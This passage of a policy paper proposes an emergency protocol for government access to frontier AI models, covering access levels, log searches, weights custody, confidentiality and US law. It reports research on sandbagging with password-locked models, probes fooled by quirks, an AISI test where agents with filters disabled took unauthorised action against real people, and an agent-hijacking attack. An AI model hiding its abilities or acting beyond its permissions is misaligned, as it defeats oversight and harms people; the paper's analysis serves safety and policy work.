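A single official can decide fastest. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting an under secretary for AI security, but would not need the under secretary's agreement. That power is for restriction orders, but a protocol could assign activation in the same way. A single official is easy to hold responsible afterwards, but may be wrong, under political pressure, or in an unrelated dispute with the developer.

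Requiring two agencies to agree guards against this but slows the decision. If each official is reachable within an hour 95% of the time, both are reachable only about 90% of the time. Rivalry could also cause a deadlock, a serious concern given the reported clash between the Treasury secretary and the National Cyber Director in June. To avoid deadlock, an agreement could follow the chemical weapons treaty, under which inspections go ahead unless enough members vote to stop them. The second agency would have one hour to object, and silence would count as consent. As a middle course, the AI Kill Switch Act would have the homeland security secretary decide on shutdown orders after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

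The developer usually has the best evidence, and it may want help. But it also has reasons to wait, including its share price and possible lawsuits. It should be able to start the protocol itself, but officials should be able to act even if it refuses.

Both sides might trust an outside expert body more than they trust each other. The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers, with continuing access to the developers' staff, records and systems. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. That is too long in an emergency, but assessors who already know the model could give an opinion much sooner. The organisations would be better as advisers than as decision-makers, because private bodies do not answer to voters and may lack the clearance to see classified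 evidence.

The best choice of who decides probably differs by stage. Either duty desk could start an alert without anyone's permission. One named official could order full activation for a listed event after hearing CAISI's view. Two agencies could share the decision when officials rely on the reserve clause or ask for the weights.

### Contacts, written findings and disputes

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register a primary, secondary and tertiary contact, and to update the details whenever they change materially. That is a sensible minimum, but the bill does not require anyone to answer at night. The June order reached Anthropic late on a Friday, and OpenAI's two key alerts came at weekends.

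Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time staff even before allowing for holidays and illness. A smaller developer could use an on-call rota instead, as long as whoever answers can freeze logs and wake an executive. Each side should also return calls on a number the other registered beforehand, so that an impostor can't fake an emergency to obtain a dangerous model.

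Activation should come with a written finding, even if it is only a page long. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to set out the facts and the main reasons before issuing a final order, but allows a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A protocol could similarly accept a short finding at activation and require a fuller one within 24 hours. The short finding should include the trigger, the evidence (including any prompts), the question officials want to answer, and the name of the person who decided.

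A developer may still dispute the trigger. If it denies that the event happened or that its model was involved, the two sides can often settle the matter by comparing logs. If it accepts the facts but argues that they do not meet the definition, the protocol could name an assessor in advance and allow six hours for an opinion.

The developer should continue the reversible steps during the dispute, such as preserving evidence and answering questions. It could wait for the opinion before handing over the weights or a version with reduced safeguards, unless two agencies certify in writing that waiting would risk serious harm. If the developer still refused, officials would have to rely on whatever legal powers they had.

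## How much access to give, for which question, and how fast

A request for "access" could mean anything from reading last month's test report to taking a copy of the weights. Officials should start from the question in their written finding, and the developer should provide the least access needed to answer it. The table lists eight access levels, ordered roughly by how much damage a leak could do. The deadlines are illustrative, and each runs from when the developer receives a written question.

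| Access level | Illustrative deadline | What has to be ready beforehand | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents and earlier test results | 2 hours | An up-to-date file on each model | Known weaknesses, trade secrets |
| 2. Usage logs and incident records | 4 hours for a first search, 24 for a fuller one | Preserved logs and staff who can search them | Customers' private conversations |
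| 3. The model as the public gets it | 1 hour | Test accounts that the developer won't ban | The prompts that get past the safeguards |
| 4. A reduced-safeguard version | 6 hours, or 72 if staff have to make one | A stored version and a sealed test environment | A dangerous tool, until the developer closes the account |
| 5. Visible reasoning (the model's written working) and activations (the numbers inside it as it runs) | 12 hours for reasoning, 48 for activations | Tools that record both | Clues to the model's design and training |
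| 6. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further | 72 hours | Reserved computing power | Recipes for removing safeguards |
| 7. Weights examined on the developer's premises | 72 hours | A secure room and approved examiners | As for levels 5 and 6, or the whole model if someone copies it |
| 8. Weights transferred to government | None in the standard terms | An approved site with suitable hardware | The whole model, permanently |

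Officials can skip levels, and would probably use the first three during the check that precedes full activation.

No developer appears to have published how long any of these steps takes in a crisis, so the parties should test the deadlines before signing the agreement. The six-hour deadline is the most doubtful, because the developer may not have a reduced-safeguard version of a model it never planned to release.

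### What evaluators need in ordinary times

Most research on access concerns tests before a model's release. Researchers classify access by how much of the model's internals testers can see or change. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. From 2022, researchers proposed "structured access", which lets testers reach some internals through a controlled interface. By 2024, Casper and colleagues had found black-box methods unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and hidden triggers.

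*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into three levels of access. The lowest provides basic documents and black-box access to the model, including versions without safety training. The next adds fine-tuning and more detail about the developer's own tests. The highest adds full access to the model's internals, which no outside evaluator appears to have tried on a closed model.

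Even the lowest package comes with at least 20 working days, which the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses. A team with six hours will probably find even less.

Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and testers who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular answer. If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 25%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. Testers who could only send prompts might try for days without seeing it. But the method works only for answers testers can write out in advance. The same probabilities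 can also help a rival work out the model's size and structure.

Documents are worth requesting at once, whatever the question. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, which let them concentrate on promising targets. UK AISI also considered such details necessary for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. But documents record only what the developer believed when it wrote them. In an emergency, they are mainly useful for choosing the first tests, and few people will have time to read more than that requires.

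### Was this model used in the attack?

Suppose investigators recover a malicious program from a hospital's server. They can give the AI developer distinctive lines of its code, the time it arrived and the internet addresses it contacted. The developer then searches its logs for matching sessions. A session that produced the same lines an hour before the break-in would be strong evidence.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something. The attacker may have used another company's model, a stolen copy, or an account whose conversations the developer never stored. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page about access for security professionals, allows "zero data retention" for some organisations. The developer should have to state which records don't exist, so that officials don't mistake missing records for a negative result.

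Officials can get this answer without taking the logs. They choose the search terms, and the developer runs the search and shows them the matching sessions, so other customers' conversations stay with the developer.

### Does the reported bypass work?

Anyone with the prompts can try a reported bypass on the public model, but repeated attempts may trigger an automatic ban. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company switched off its banning system for British testers. The developer should also keep the model and its safeguards as they were when the report arrived, because its engineers may patch the flaw before the testers begin.

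Once the testers know that a bypass works, they have to find out how much it unlocks. They can run the same task on weaker models, as Anthropic did in June, and on a reduced-safeguard version of the same model. If the reduced-safeguard version's answers are no more dangerous, the bypass has exposed what the model can do on that task. If they are much more dangerous, the remaining safeguards are still blocking some of what the model can do.

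An early assessment can also understate the risk. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It later combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could give an attacker control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. A protocol should let testers reopen a dismissed finding without a new activation.

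### Could the model do worse with its safeguards off?

Government testers can answer this question most directly with a reduced-safeguard version. The most useful arrangement is to give them a set of versions, from wholly unprotected to fully protected, as Anthropic has done, so that they can see which layer of protection stops which request. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to unreleased safeguards, to models with some protections removed, and to the reasoning of its safety monitors. With that access, the institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

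It is still hard to rule out an ability by testing. Suppose a model writes a working attack once in every 1,000 attempts. A team that makes 300 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no working attacks, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts can expect about ten.

Reduced-safeguard versions can cause harm even if nobody leaks them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which staff had disabled some safety filters and left the agents with access to the open internet. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The agents had been taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one target, a software developer, refused malicious code the agents had submitted, and that AISI found no resulting harm.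 Testers in a hurry are more likely to make this kind of mistake, so a sealed environment should be a condition of the six-hour deadline.

A model might also perform badly in tests because it is hiding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which performed worse in some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

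In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use detectors that read the models' activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was holding back and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore the full performance of every model that had been holding back. But the team still classified only two of the five correctly, because training sometimes improved the harmless models too.

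Officials in an emergency could accept that weakness, because they mostly need to know what a model can do and can find out later whether it was hiding anything. But the study was small, and Taylor and colleagues caution that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own.

Fine-tuning can also show how dangerous a thief could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used the company's best reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for succeeding at a task, to make its open-weight gpt-oss models as capable as possible in dangerous fields. Simpler training on examples did little to improve the models' hacking ability. Officials who get only a basic fine-tuning tool may therefore underestimate what a well-funded thief could achieve. The developer's engineers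 could do the reinforcement learning on their own equipment while officials set the tasks and watch, but they would rarely finish in the first few days.

### Is the model acting against its operators?

This question is about what a model tends to do, which is harder to establish than what it can do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* draws the same distinction and describes tests for such behaviour as still at an early stage. In the first hours, officials would do better to ask what the model has already done. They can learn much of this from logs, especially network records that the model can't edit. After its July incident, UK AISI scanned around 40,000 old test transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

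A model's visible reasoning comes next. Agents often write out a plan before acting on it, and a written plan to get around a restriction is good evidence that the action was not an accident. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that it was an accident, because a model can act on something it never wrote down.

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, might reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. Researchers train a simple detector, called a probe, on activations recorded while the model is being honest and while it is being deceptive, then check which pattern appears during the incident. In the contest, probes did better than reading transcripts, but the team that trained the models could fool the probes with harmless quirks such as double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026)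 also cites findings that probes vary between models and often fail on unfamiliar kinds of deception. An alarming probe result is a reason to keep a model paused while people investigate further, but it is too weak to establish whether the model was deceptive.

Fully explaining an incident takes weeks. When Anthropic had to explain cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it gave METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and let staff share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic set the first term at eight weeks, with an option to extend it. An emergency protocol needs a way to pass its evidence to an inquiry of this length, but the decision whether to keep running the model can't wait for the result.

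### Examining weights without taking them

For weights, the nearest equivalent to the managed access used in chemical and nuclear inspections is "de facto white-box" access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses this term for access that lets testers run any process on a model but not copy its parameters. Officials would write a program that, for example, records activations during a suspicious task, and the developer's computers would run it and return the results. Officials could do this remotely or in a secure room at the developer's offices.

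The developer could reasonably shield its training data, the details of the model's design and the identities of unconnected customers, but not the model's answers or reasoning from the agreed tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a few members of the inspection team could read especially sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Using a summary would be risky if the AI system that writes it is similar to the model under suspicion.

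Spot checks can discourage a developer from withholding too much. If 1% of the records it withheld were relevant, a random sample of 300 would include at least one relevant record about 95% of the time. This works for a narrow set of records, such as the accounts that shared an internet address with the attacker. A sample of 300 from a billion ordinary sessions would almost certainly miss the few that matter.

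Officials also need assurance that they are testing the right model. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights at the alert stage, and examiners on site could watch staff compute it again before the tests. This would reveal a later substitution, but not one made before the alert. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits and judge the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

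### Whether a government should hold its own copy

The argument for transferring weights is that every other level of access depends on the developer being able and willing to provide it. An intruder could lock the company out of its own servers, or managers could refuse to cooperate. Refusals do happen under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic declined to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its 1 September 2026 launch, although similar American bodies got it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Classified tests are another reason to transfer weights, because officials can't put secret nuclear data on a company's ordinary servers.

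But a developer that has been locked out or refuses to help won't send the weights either. In those cases, the government would need to have a copy before the emergency starts, which is a much larger concession than a transfer during one. The copy would also go out of date. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, and has since added Mythos 5.2. If Britain had held the weights of Mythos 5, it still could not have tested Mythos 5.1. A government would need a new copy every few months from every developer.

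Each copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. If the developer's site and a government site each had a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one of them would be almost 4%. Storing several developers' models in a single government vault would add another risk, because one break-in could expose them all.

Officials could also have the file and still be unable to use it. Sending two terabytes, an illustrative size for a large model, would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. Officials would then need a great many specialised chips, the software that runs the model, and people who know how to operate it. Charnock and colleagues note that the surrounding software can greatly affect performance even when the model stays the same.

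On-site access looks like the better default for examination. Examiners on site can answer all four of the questions above, and they could run many classified tests in a room at the developer's offices that the government has approved for secret work. The strongest remaining argument for a separate copy is that a crisis might put the developer's site out of action.

A sealed copy could cover that gap. For example, the developer could store encrypted weights at a second site and split the key into three parts, any two of which would open the file. The developer, the government and an independent custodian would hold one part each. The government couldn't open the copy alone, and the developer couldn't block access if the custodian accepted that the agreed conditions existed. The developer would still have to replace the copy after each release, which smaller developers might find too expensive.

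### Using a model to respond to the crisis

Operational access should have its own clause. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has already run into many of the problems that the clause would have to address.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the project's launch in April, which gave eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview to scan important software. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Federal agencies had no agreed way to join. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that agencies were asking the White House budget office whether they could use the model, while the White House and Anthropic discussed possible terms.

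Anthropic planned to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the White House objected, partly because it feared that the company lacked the computing capacity to serve so many without slowing the government's own use. The NSA was among the users. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint", in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

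Outsiders can't tell who was right, but a protocol could avoid the argument by stating how much access the developer must provide. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which cover the cost of using a model but don't guarantee access when everyone needs it at once. Reserving a number of tokens per minute would guarantee it. The clause should also rank the users, perhaps with victims of a continuing attack ahead of agencies doing routine scans, and set aside some of the developer's staff. Anthropic has reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

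Rules on permitted use can hinder legitimate responders. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered verified users three tiers of access with fewer safeguards, and Glasswing members are moving to the highest. By default, an organisation may use the tools only on its own systems, so a security firm would need separate approval to help a hospital, which takes about a week. Every tier bans denial-of-service attacks, so officials couldn't use the model to knock an attacker's server offline. An emergency clause should allow help to verified victims from the start and list the actions that remain banned. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses shows the risk of leaving that list until a crisis.

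The clause should also let users pass on what they find. Anthropic changed its limits on sharing Glasswing's findings in May 2026, after Representative Josh Gottheimer and others objected. In a letter reported by Quartz (2026), Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

Choosing who gets access is the most political part. Anthropic and OpenAI had come to help decide which defenders could use the strongest tools (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*). When Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in June, it looked for those where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Later that month, the government chose instead, letting more than 100 companies and institutions return to Mythos 5, but it was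 unclear which ones (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). OpenAI also limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

Neither method would pick out a small hospital that came to notice only when it was attacked. Executive Order 14409 has developers and the government choose trusted partners together, which is sensible for a list they draw up in advance. For victims, the protocol needs a quicker rule, such as access within four hours of either duty desk confirming the attack. Anthropic's ordinary target is two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for the middle tier.

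Many victims don't need to prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only a result, such as a suggested patch. With these products, an impostor who passed a rushed identity check would get a patch rather than a hacking tool. Developers could offer them to every confirmed victim and reserve direct access for trained responders.

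Even approved users can lose access for administrative reasons. Anthropic's highest tier allows up to 25 users by default, and an organisation that exceeds this in the company's developer console loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. An agency that added staff for a night shift during an attack could cut off all its users. The emergency terms should suspend the limit and require the developer to phone the agency before withdrawing access for any other reason.

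## Confidentiality and security of what is handed over

An activation can give officials access to a developer's most valuable property and its customers' private conversations within hours. Officials may also have to show the developer classified tests or intelligence, so the confidentiality terms have to bind both sides.

| What changes hands | What someone could do with it | Who would suffer |
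|---|---|---|
| Weights, or an account on a reduced-safeguard version | Run attacks with little or nothing to block them | The public, and the developer |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods and safeguard designs | Copy the product, or plan a way past its safeguards | The developer and its customers |
| Unpatched software flaws that the model found | Break into systems before a fix exists | Everyone who uses the software |
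| Users' conversations | Expose, blackmail or prosecute people | Users, most of whom had no part in the emergency |
| Classified test methods and intelligence | Train a model to pass the tests, or work out how officials learned of an attacker | The government and its sources |

The government and the developer will protect their own secrets when they negotiate. Third parties, such as a hospital with flawed software or a person whose conversation turns up in a log search, will not be represented, so the terms need to protect them explicitly.

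### What officials may use it for

Officials should use the material only to answer the question in their written finding and to respond to the emergency it describes. Executive Order 14409 calls for limits on use but sets none, so a protocol has to specify them. It should explicitly ban three uses.

The first use to ban is regulatory enforcement. Officials searching logs for a hospital's attacker might notice that the developer has kept customers' data longer than its privacy policy allows. If they could pass this to a regulator, the next developer's lawyers would want to read every log before handing it over. The ban need not give the developer immunity, since a regulator could still open its own case and demand the same logs. A federal law on critical infrastructure takes this approach. It stops agencies from using a company's voluntary submission directly in a civil suit without the company's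 consent, but lets them use whatever they obtain independently. It also makes an exception for criminal investigations, and a protocol probably should too, because few officials would sign a promise to ignore a serious crime.

A less obvious risk is in procurement, where an official who had seen a model's test failures could press its developer for a lower price or steer a contract to a rival. The simplest protection is to deny purchasing staff access to the material.

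Officials should also avoid disclosing this material to the developer's competitors. They could easily do so by accident, for example by pasting test transcripts into another company's AI system to get a summary. Contractors who work for several developers pose a similar problem.

Officials should need separate authority to use the material for anything else. That could be a written decision from someone outside the response team, naming the law that allows the new use, with notice to the developer beforehand. The team should not have to wait for that decision if it finds a specific threat to someone's life.

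### Handling, deletion and breaches

The protocol should name the people who may see each kind of material, and both sides should update the list before an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, has some useful terms for auditors. It would let a developer restrict note-taking and copying, or require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises. The independent organisations that assess the largest developers would have to describe any material limit on their access in their reports, which should discourage developers from using security as an excuse to hide things.

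Model weights and versions with reduced safeguards should be kept on isolated systems with no route to the open internet, as UK AISI's July incident showed. Every login, query and file transfer should go into a log that the examiners can't edit. The developer should get a copy of the entries about its own model, with classified details removed, so that it can spot an unfamiliar name or a download at an unusual hour.

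Deletion is harder to prove than access. A signed certificate of deletion shows only that someone promised to delete the model. The developer should instead encrypt each copy with a separate key and let the government's machines use that key only inside a sealed environment. When access ends, the developer destroys the key, which makes any encrypted copies and backups useless. Someone could still have made an unencrypted copy while the key was active, so the access logs are needed as further evidence.

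Under federal records law, agencies can't destroy their records just because a contract requires it. A pending lawsuit or information request can also oblige them to keep material. The protocol should therefore specify in advance what will be deleted and what the government will keep. Weights, model copies and raw user data could stay the developer's property, lent for the emergency and deleted within, say, seven days of its end. The government would keep its written findings, its access logs and enough of the test transcripts to support its conclusions.

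The government should tell the developer within an hour of suspecting a leak of weights or a reduced-safeguard version, and within 24 hours of suspecting any other leak, without waiting for confirmation. The developer can't close accounts, change keys or block the leaked prompts until it knows about the leak. A developer that suspects it has leaked classified tests should have the same duty to the government.

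### What American law already protects

Four federal laws support these clauses. Congress wrote all of them with information in mind, and none mentions AI models.

| Law | What it protects | Does it cover the model itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Business secrets that reach a federal employee | Probably |
| Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside government | Probably, if weights count as a record |
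| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Security information that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security | Probably not |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Signs of cyber threats, and defences against them | Almost certainly not |

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses the job. The wording is broad enough to cover model weights as well as documents. But the Act punishes only disclosure, so an official who misused the model without revealing the secret would not break it. It also applies only to federal employees and a few narrow groups. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived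 guide for prosecutors, lists the defendant's status as an officer or employee among the things prosecutors must prove. An outside assessor working under contract may well fall outside the Act and should sign a nondisclosure agreement.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside government. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A written promise in the protocol would strengthen the developer's position. The exemption applies less clearly to CAISI's own test results, because the agency produced them itself. The risk of disclosure is another reason to leave weights on the developer's servers, since the agency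 would then have no copy for anyone to request.

The 2002 law offers stronger protection but covers less. The U.S. Code (2024) exempts material about the security of critical infrastructure from disclosure under federal, state and local records laws if the company marks it with a set statement. If the company shares the material by phone, it can send the statement in writing within a reasonable time. But the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2026) name Homeland Security as the only agency covered. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so a developer that sent CAISI a list of flaws in hospital software would not get this protection. The law also covers only voluntary submissions, so it would not protect material that Homeland Security had used legal powers to obtain. A protocol could have developers report flaws of this kind to Homeland Security first, with the statement already printed on the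 form.

### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 law contains the best wording for a drafter to borrow. Under the version in the U.S. Code, a company that shares a "cyber threat indicator" with the government keeps its trade-secret protection, and agencies must withhold the indicator from the public. Officials may use it only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. They can't use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, but it may inform rules on the security of information systems.

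Malicious code, attackers' internet addresses and software flaws fit well within the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Whether the law covers jailbreaks is less certain. It covers ways of defeating a security control, but it defines such controls as protecting computer systems and their data, whereas a model's safeguards mostly protect other people from the model. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI.

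Homeland Security's automated system also passes indicators to all the designated federal agencies in real time. That suits a malicious web address but would defeat a rule that only named staff may see the information. Developers should therefore use the system to share signs of an attack and keep prompts, transcripts and safeguard designs out of it.

As of 5 December 2026 the law is in force, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress acts. It lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding bill then moved the latest deadline from the end of September to December. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the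 law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who wants new limits on Homeland Security's cyber agency in return for renewal.

A protocol can copy the law's use limits into a contract, so that they still apply if the law lapses. It can't do the same for the exemption from public records requests or the protection from lawsuits, because only Congress can grant those. Both duty desks should check at each activation whether the law is still in force, and the protocol should list what the developer would stop sharing if it had lapsed.

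### Two bills with different gaps

Two of the bills pending in Congress would add their own exemptions. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that reach the Commerce Department through its independent verification scheme. It has no such exemption for incident reports, the bill's closest equivalent to an emergency notice. Officials would have to limit access to those reports to staff who need to know, but to withhold them from someone who requested them, the department would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another general ground.

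The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, is broader: it would exempt any nonpublic information that a covered company submits under the act, and it would override state, local and tribal records laws too. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports but would not protect the copies they hold.

Since 2009, a new law has had to cite paragraph (b)(3) of the Freedom of Information Act to exempt information from disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act cites that paragraph, but the FRONTIER Act cites only the section as a whole. A judge might still give effect to what Congress plainly meant, but someone requesting the records could argue that the FRONTIER Act's exemption is invalid. Adding one line that cites the paragraph could remove that argument.

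The AI Kill Switch Act has gaps too. The exemption would usually not cover a report from a victim such as Hugging Face, because the victim would not be a covered company in the case. It is also unclear whether material that officials collect themselves during an inspection counts as "submitted" by the company. Neither bill contains a general ban on using the material to penalise the company that supplied it, whereas the AI Incident Reporting Act would ban such use of reports.

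### Users' conversations

Customers' data needs separate treatment because it isn't the developer's to give away. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing what their customers write or store. It also restricts giving the government records about customers, such as names and login times. A cautious developer will assume that the Act applies to chatbot conversations, though how far it covers them is debatable, particularly if the company's terms let it read conversations for its own purposes, such as training.

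The Act's emergency exception appears in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications or Records* (2026). A provider may give the government communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The communications must relate to that emergency, and the same test applies to customer records.

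An attack that disables a hospital's ventilators would qualify for the exception. The theft of $50 million from a bank probably would not, and neither would a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was in physical danger. The exception is therefore narrower than several of the triggers a protocol might list. Its use is also optional and depends on what the developer believes about the danger, so officials should put the facts about the danger in writing. If the developer isn't persuaded, officials will need a warrant or another legal order.

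Another exception lets a provider disclose communications where necessary to protect its own rights or property, which could cover the sessions of someone stealing its weights. A provider can also give account records, though not the conversations themselves, to people outside government. A developer could therefore sometimes tell a victim which account had attacked it even when the developer couldn't tell CAISI.

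While the 2015 law is in force, it also allows companies to share cyber threat indicators despite any other law. A developer could therefore pass on malicious code from an attacker's session even if no life was at risk, but it would first have to remove personal information that it knew had no direct link to the threat.

A contract between the developer and the government can't waive these limits. The Act lets a provider disclose a conversation with the consent of a party to the communication or, for remote computing services, the subscriber, so the developer can't consent for its customers. It could ask them for permission in its terms of service, but a court might doubt that a sentence in a long document amounted to real consent to government searches. If officials direct a developer's searches under a standing agreement, a court could also treat the developer as the government's agent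 and apply the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

These rules affect the log search that a protocol would rely on to identify an attacker. The developer can search its own records, but showing officials the matching sessions is a disclosure. The developer should first report whether there was a match, without naming the account or quoting the conversation. A lawyer on call would then identify the exception that applied, or ask officials to get an order while the developer preserved the records.

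The Act's section on voluntary disclosure doesn't require anyone to tell users that their data was disclosed. It requires the attorney general to report to Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received data from in emergencies, but that count would not include disclosures to CAISI. The protocol should fill both gaps. The developer could notify affected users within 90 days unless a court allowed more time, and CAISI could publish its own annual count.

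### When secrecy stops others from protecting themselves

Every rule so far limits who learns what, which can leave people exposed in an emergency. Suppose an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in software that 2,000 hospitals run, and breaks into one of them. If the developer and officials tell nobody, the other 1,999 can't defend themselves. But if they send every hospital a full description, it will probably leak, and more attackers will learn of the flaw before a patch exists.

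How long to keep a flaw secret depends mainly on who already knows about it. If only testers have found it, secrecy until a patch is ready protects everyone. Once attackers are using it, secrecy mostly stops defenders from learning about it. Warnings should therefore go out faster when an attack is under way, and they can often omit the details. For example, hospitals could learn which feature to switch off without learning what is wrong with it.

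The 2002 law supports this approach by letting the government issue warnings based on companies' submissions, as long as it takes steps to protect the source and any proprietary information. The 2015 law helps developers warn one another directly. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes, though recipients must respect any lawful restrictions the sender sets. A developer could therefore share an attack technique with its rivals that night, without the months of preparation that a Defense Production Act agreement takes.

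The following deadlines are illustrative.

| Who hears | What they need | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | What the attacker did, and which credentials to change | 1 hour after either duty desk confirms the attack |
| Other developers | The technique, once testers have reproduced it | 6 hours |
| Infrastructure operators | Signs of the attack and a temporary defence | 12 hours, or 2 if the attack is spreading |
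| The maker of flawed software | The flaw and a way to reproduce it | 24 hours, or 2 if attackers are using it |
| The public | What happened and what people can do about it | 72 hours, or sooner if people can protect themselves |

The developer shouldn't decide whether to send these warnings, because it has its own reasons to stay quiet. But it should see the text first and have an hour to correct errors or mark trade secrets. Intelligence agencies have a conflict of interest too, since a flaw that threatens hospitals may also be useful for spying. One named civilian official should therefore decide, perhaps the head of Homeland Security's cyber agency, whose job already includes warning infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse for software flaws set up by Executive Order 14409 could distribute the patches.

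The warnings should go out on schedule unless that official delays one in writing. Each delay could last up to 24 hours, and the official would have to give a new reason to extend it. Nobody should be able to delay telling a victim how to stop a continuing attack. The official could withhold the attacker's identity for longer if police were about to make an arrest.

The developer's customers may also need to know if officials restrict the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a shutdown order to tell users, as soon as practicable, how the order might affect them. A hospital using the model to find security flaws in its network would then have some chance to switch to another model.

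### Staff who change jobs, and engineers without clearance

People move between government and AI companies, so an examiner who spends a week inside one developer's systems may join a rival six months later and bring what they learned. The Trade Secrets Act applies to disclosures someone makes while a federal employee, so it probably would not cover what the examiner discloses after leaving government. Ordinary trade-secret law would apply, but the developer would have to discover the leak and sue.

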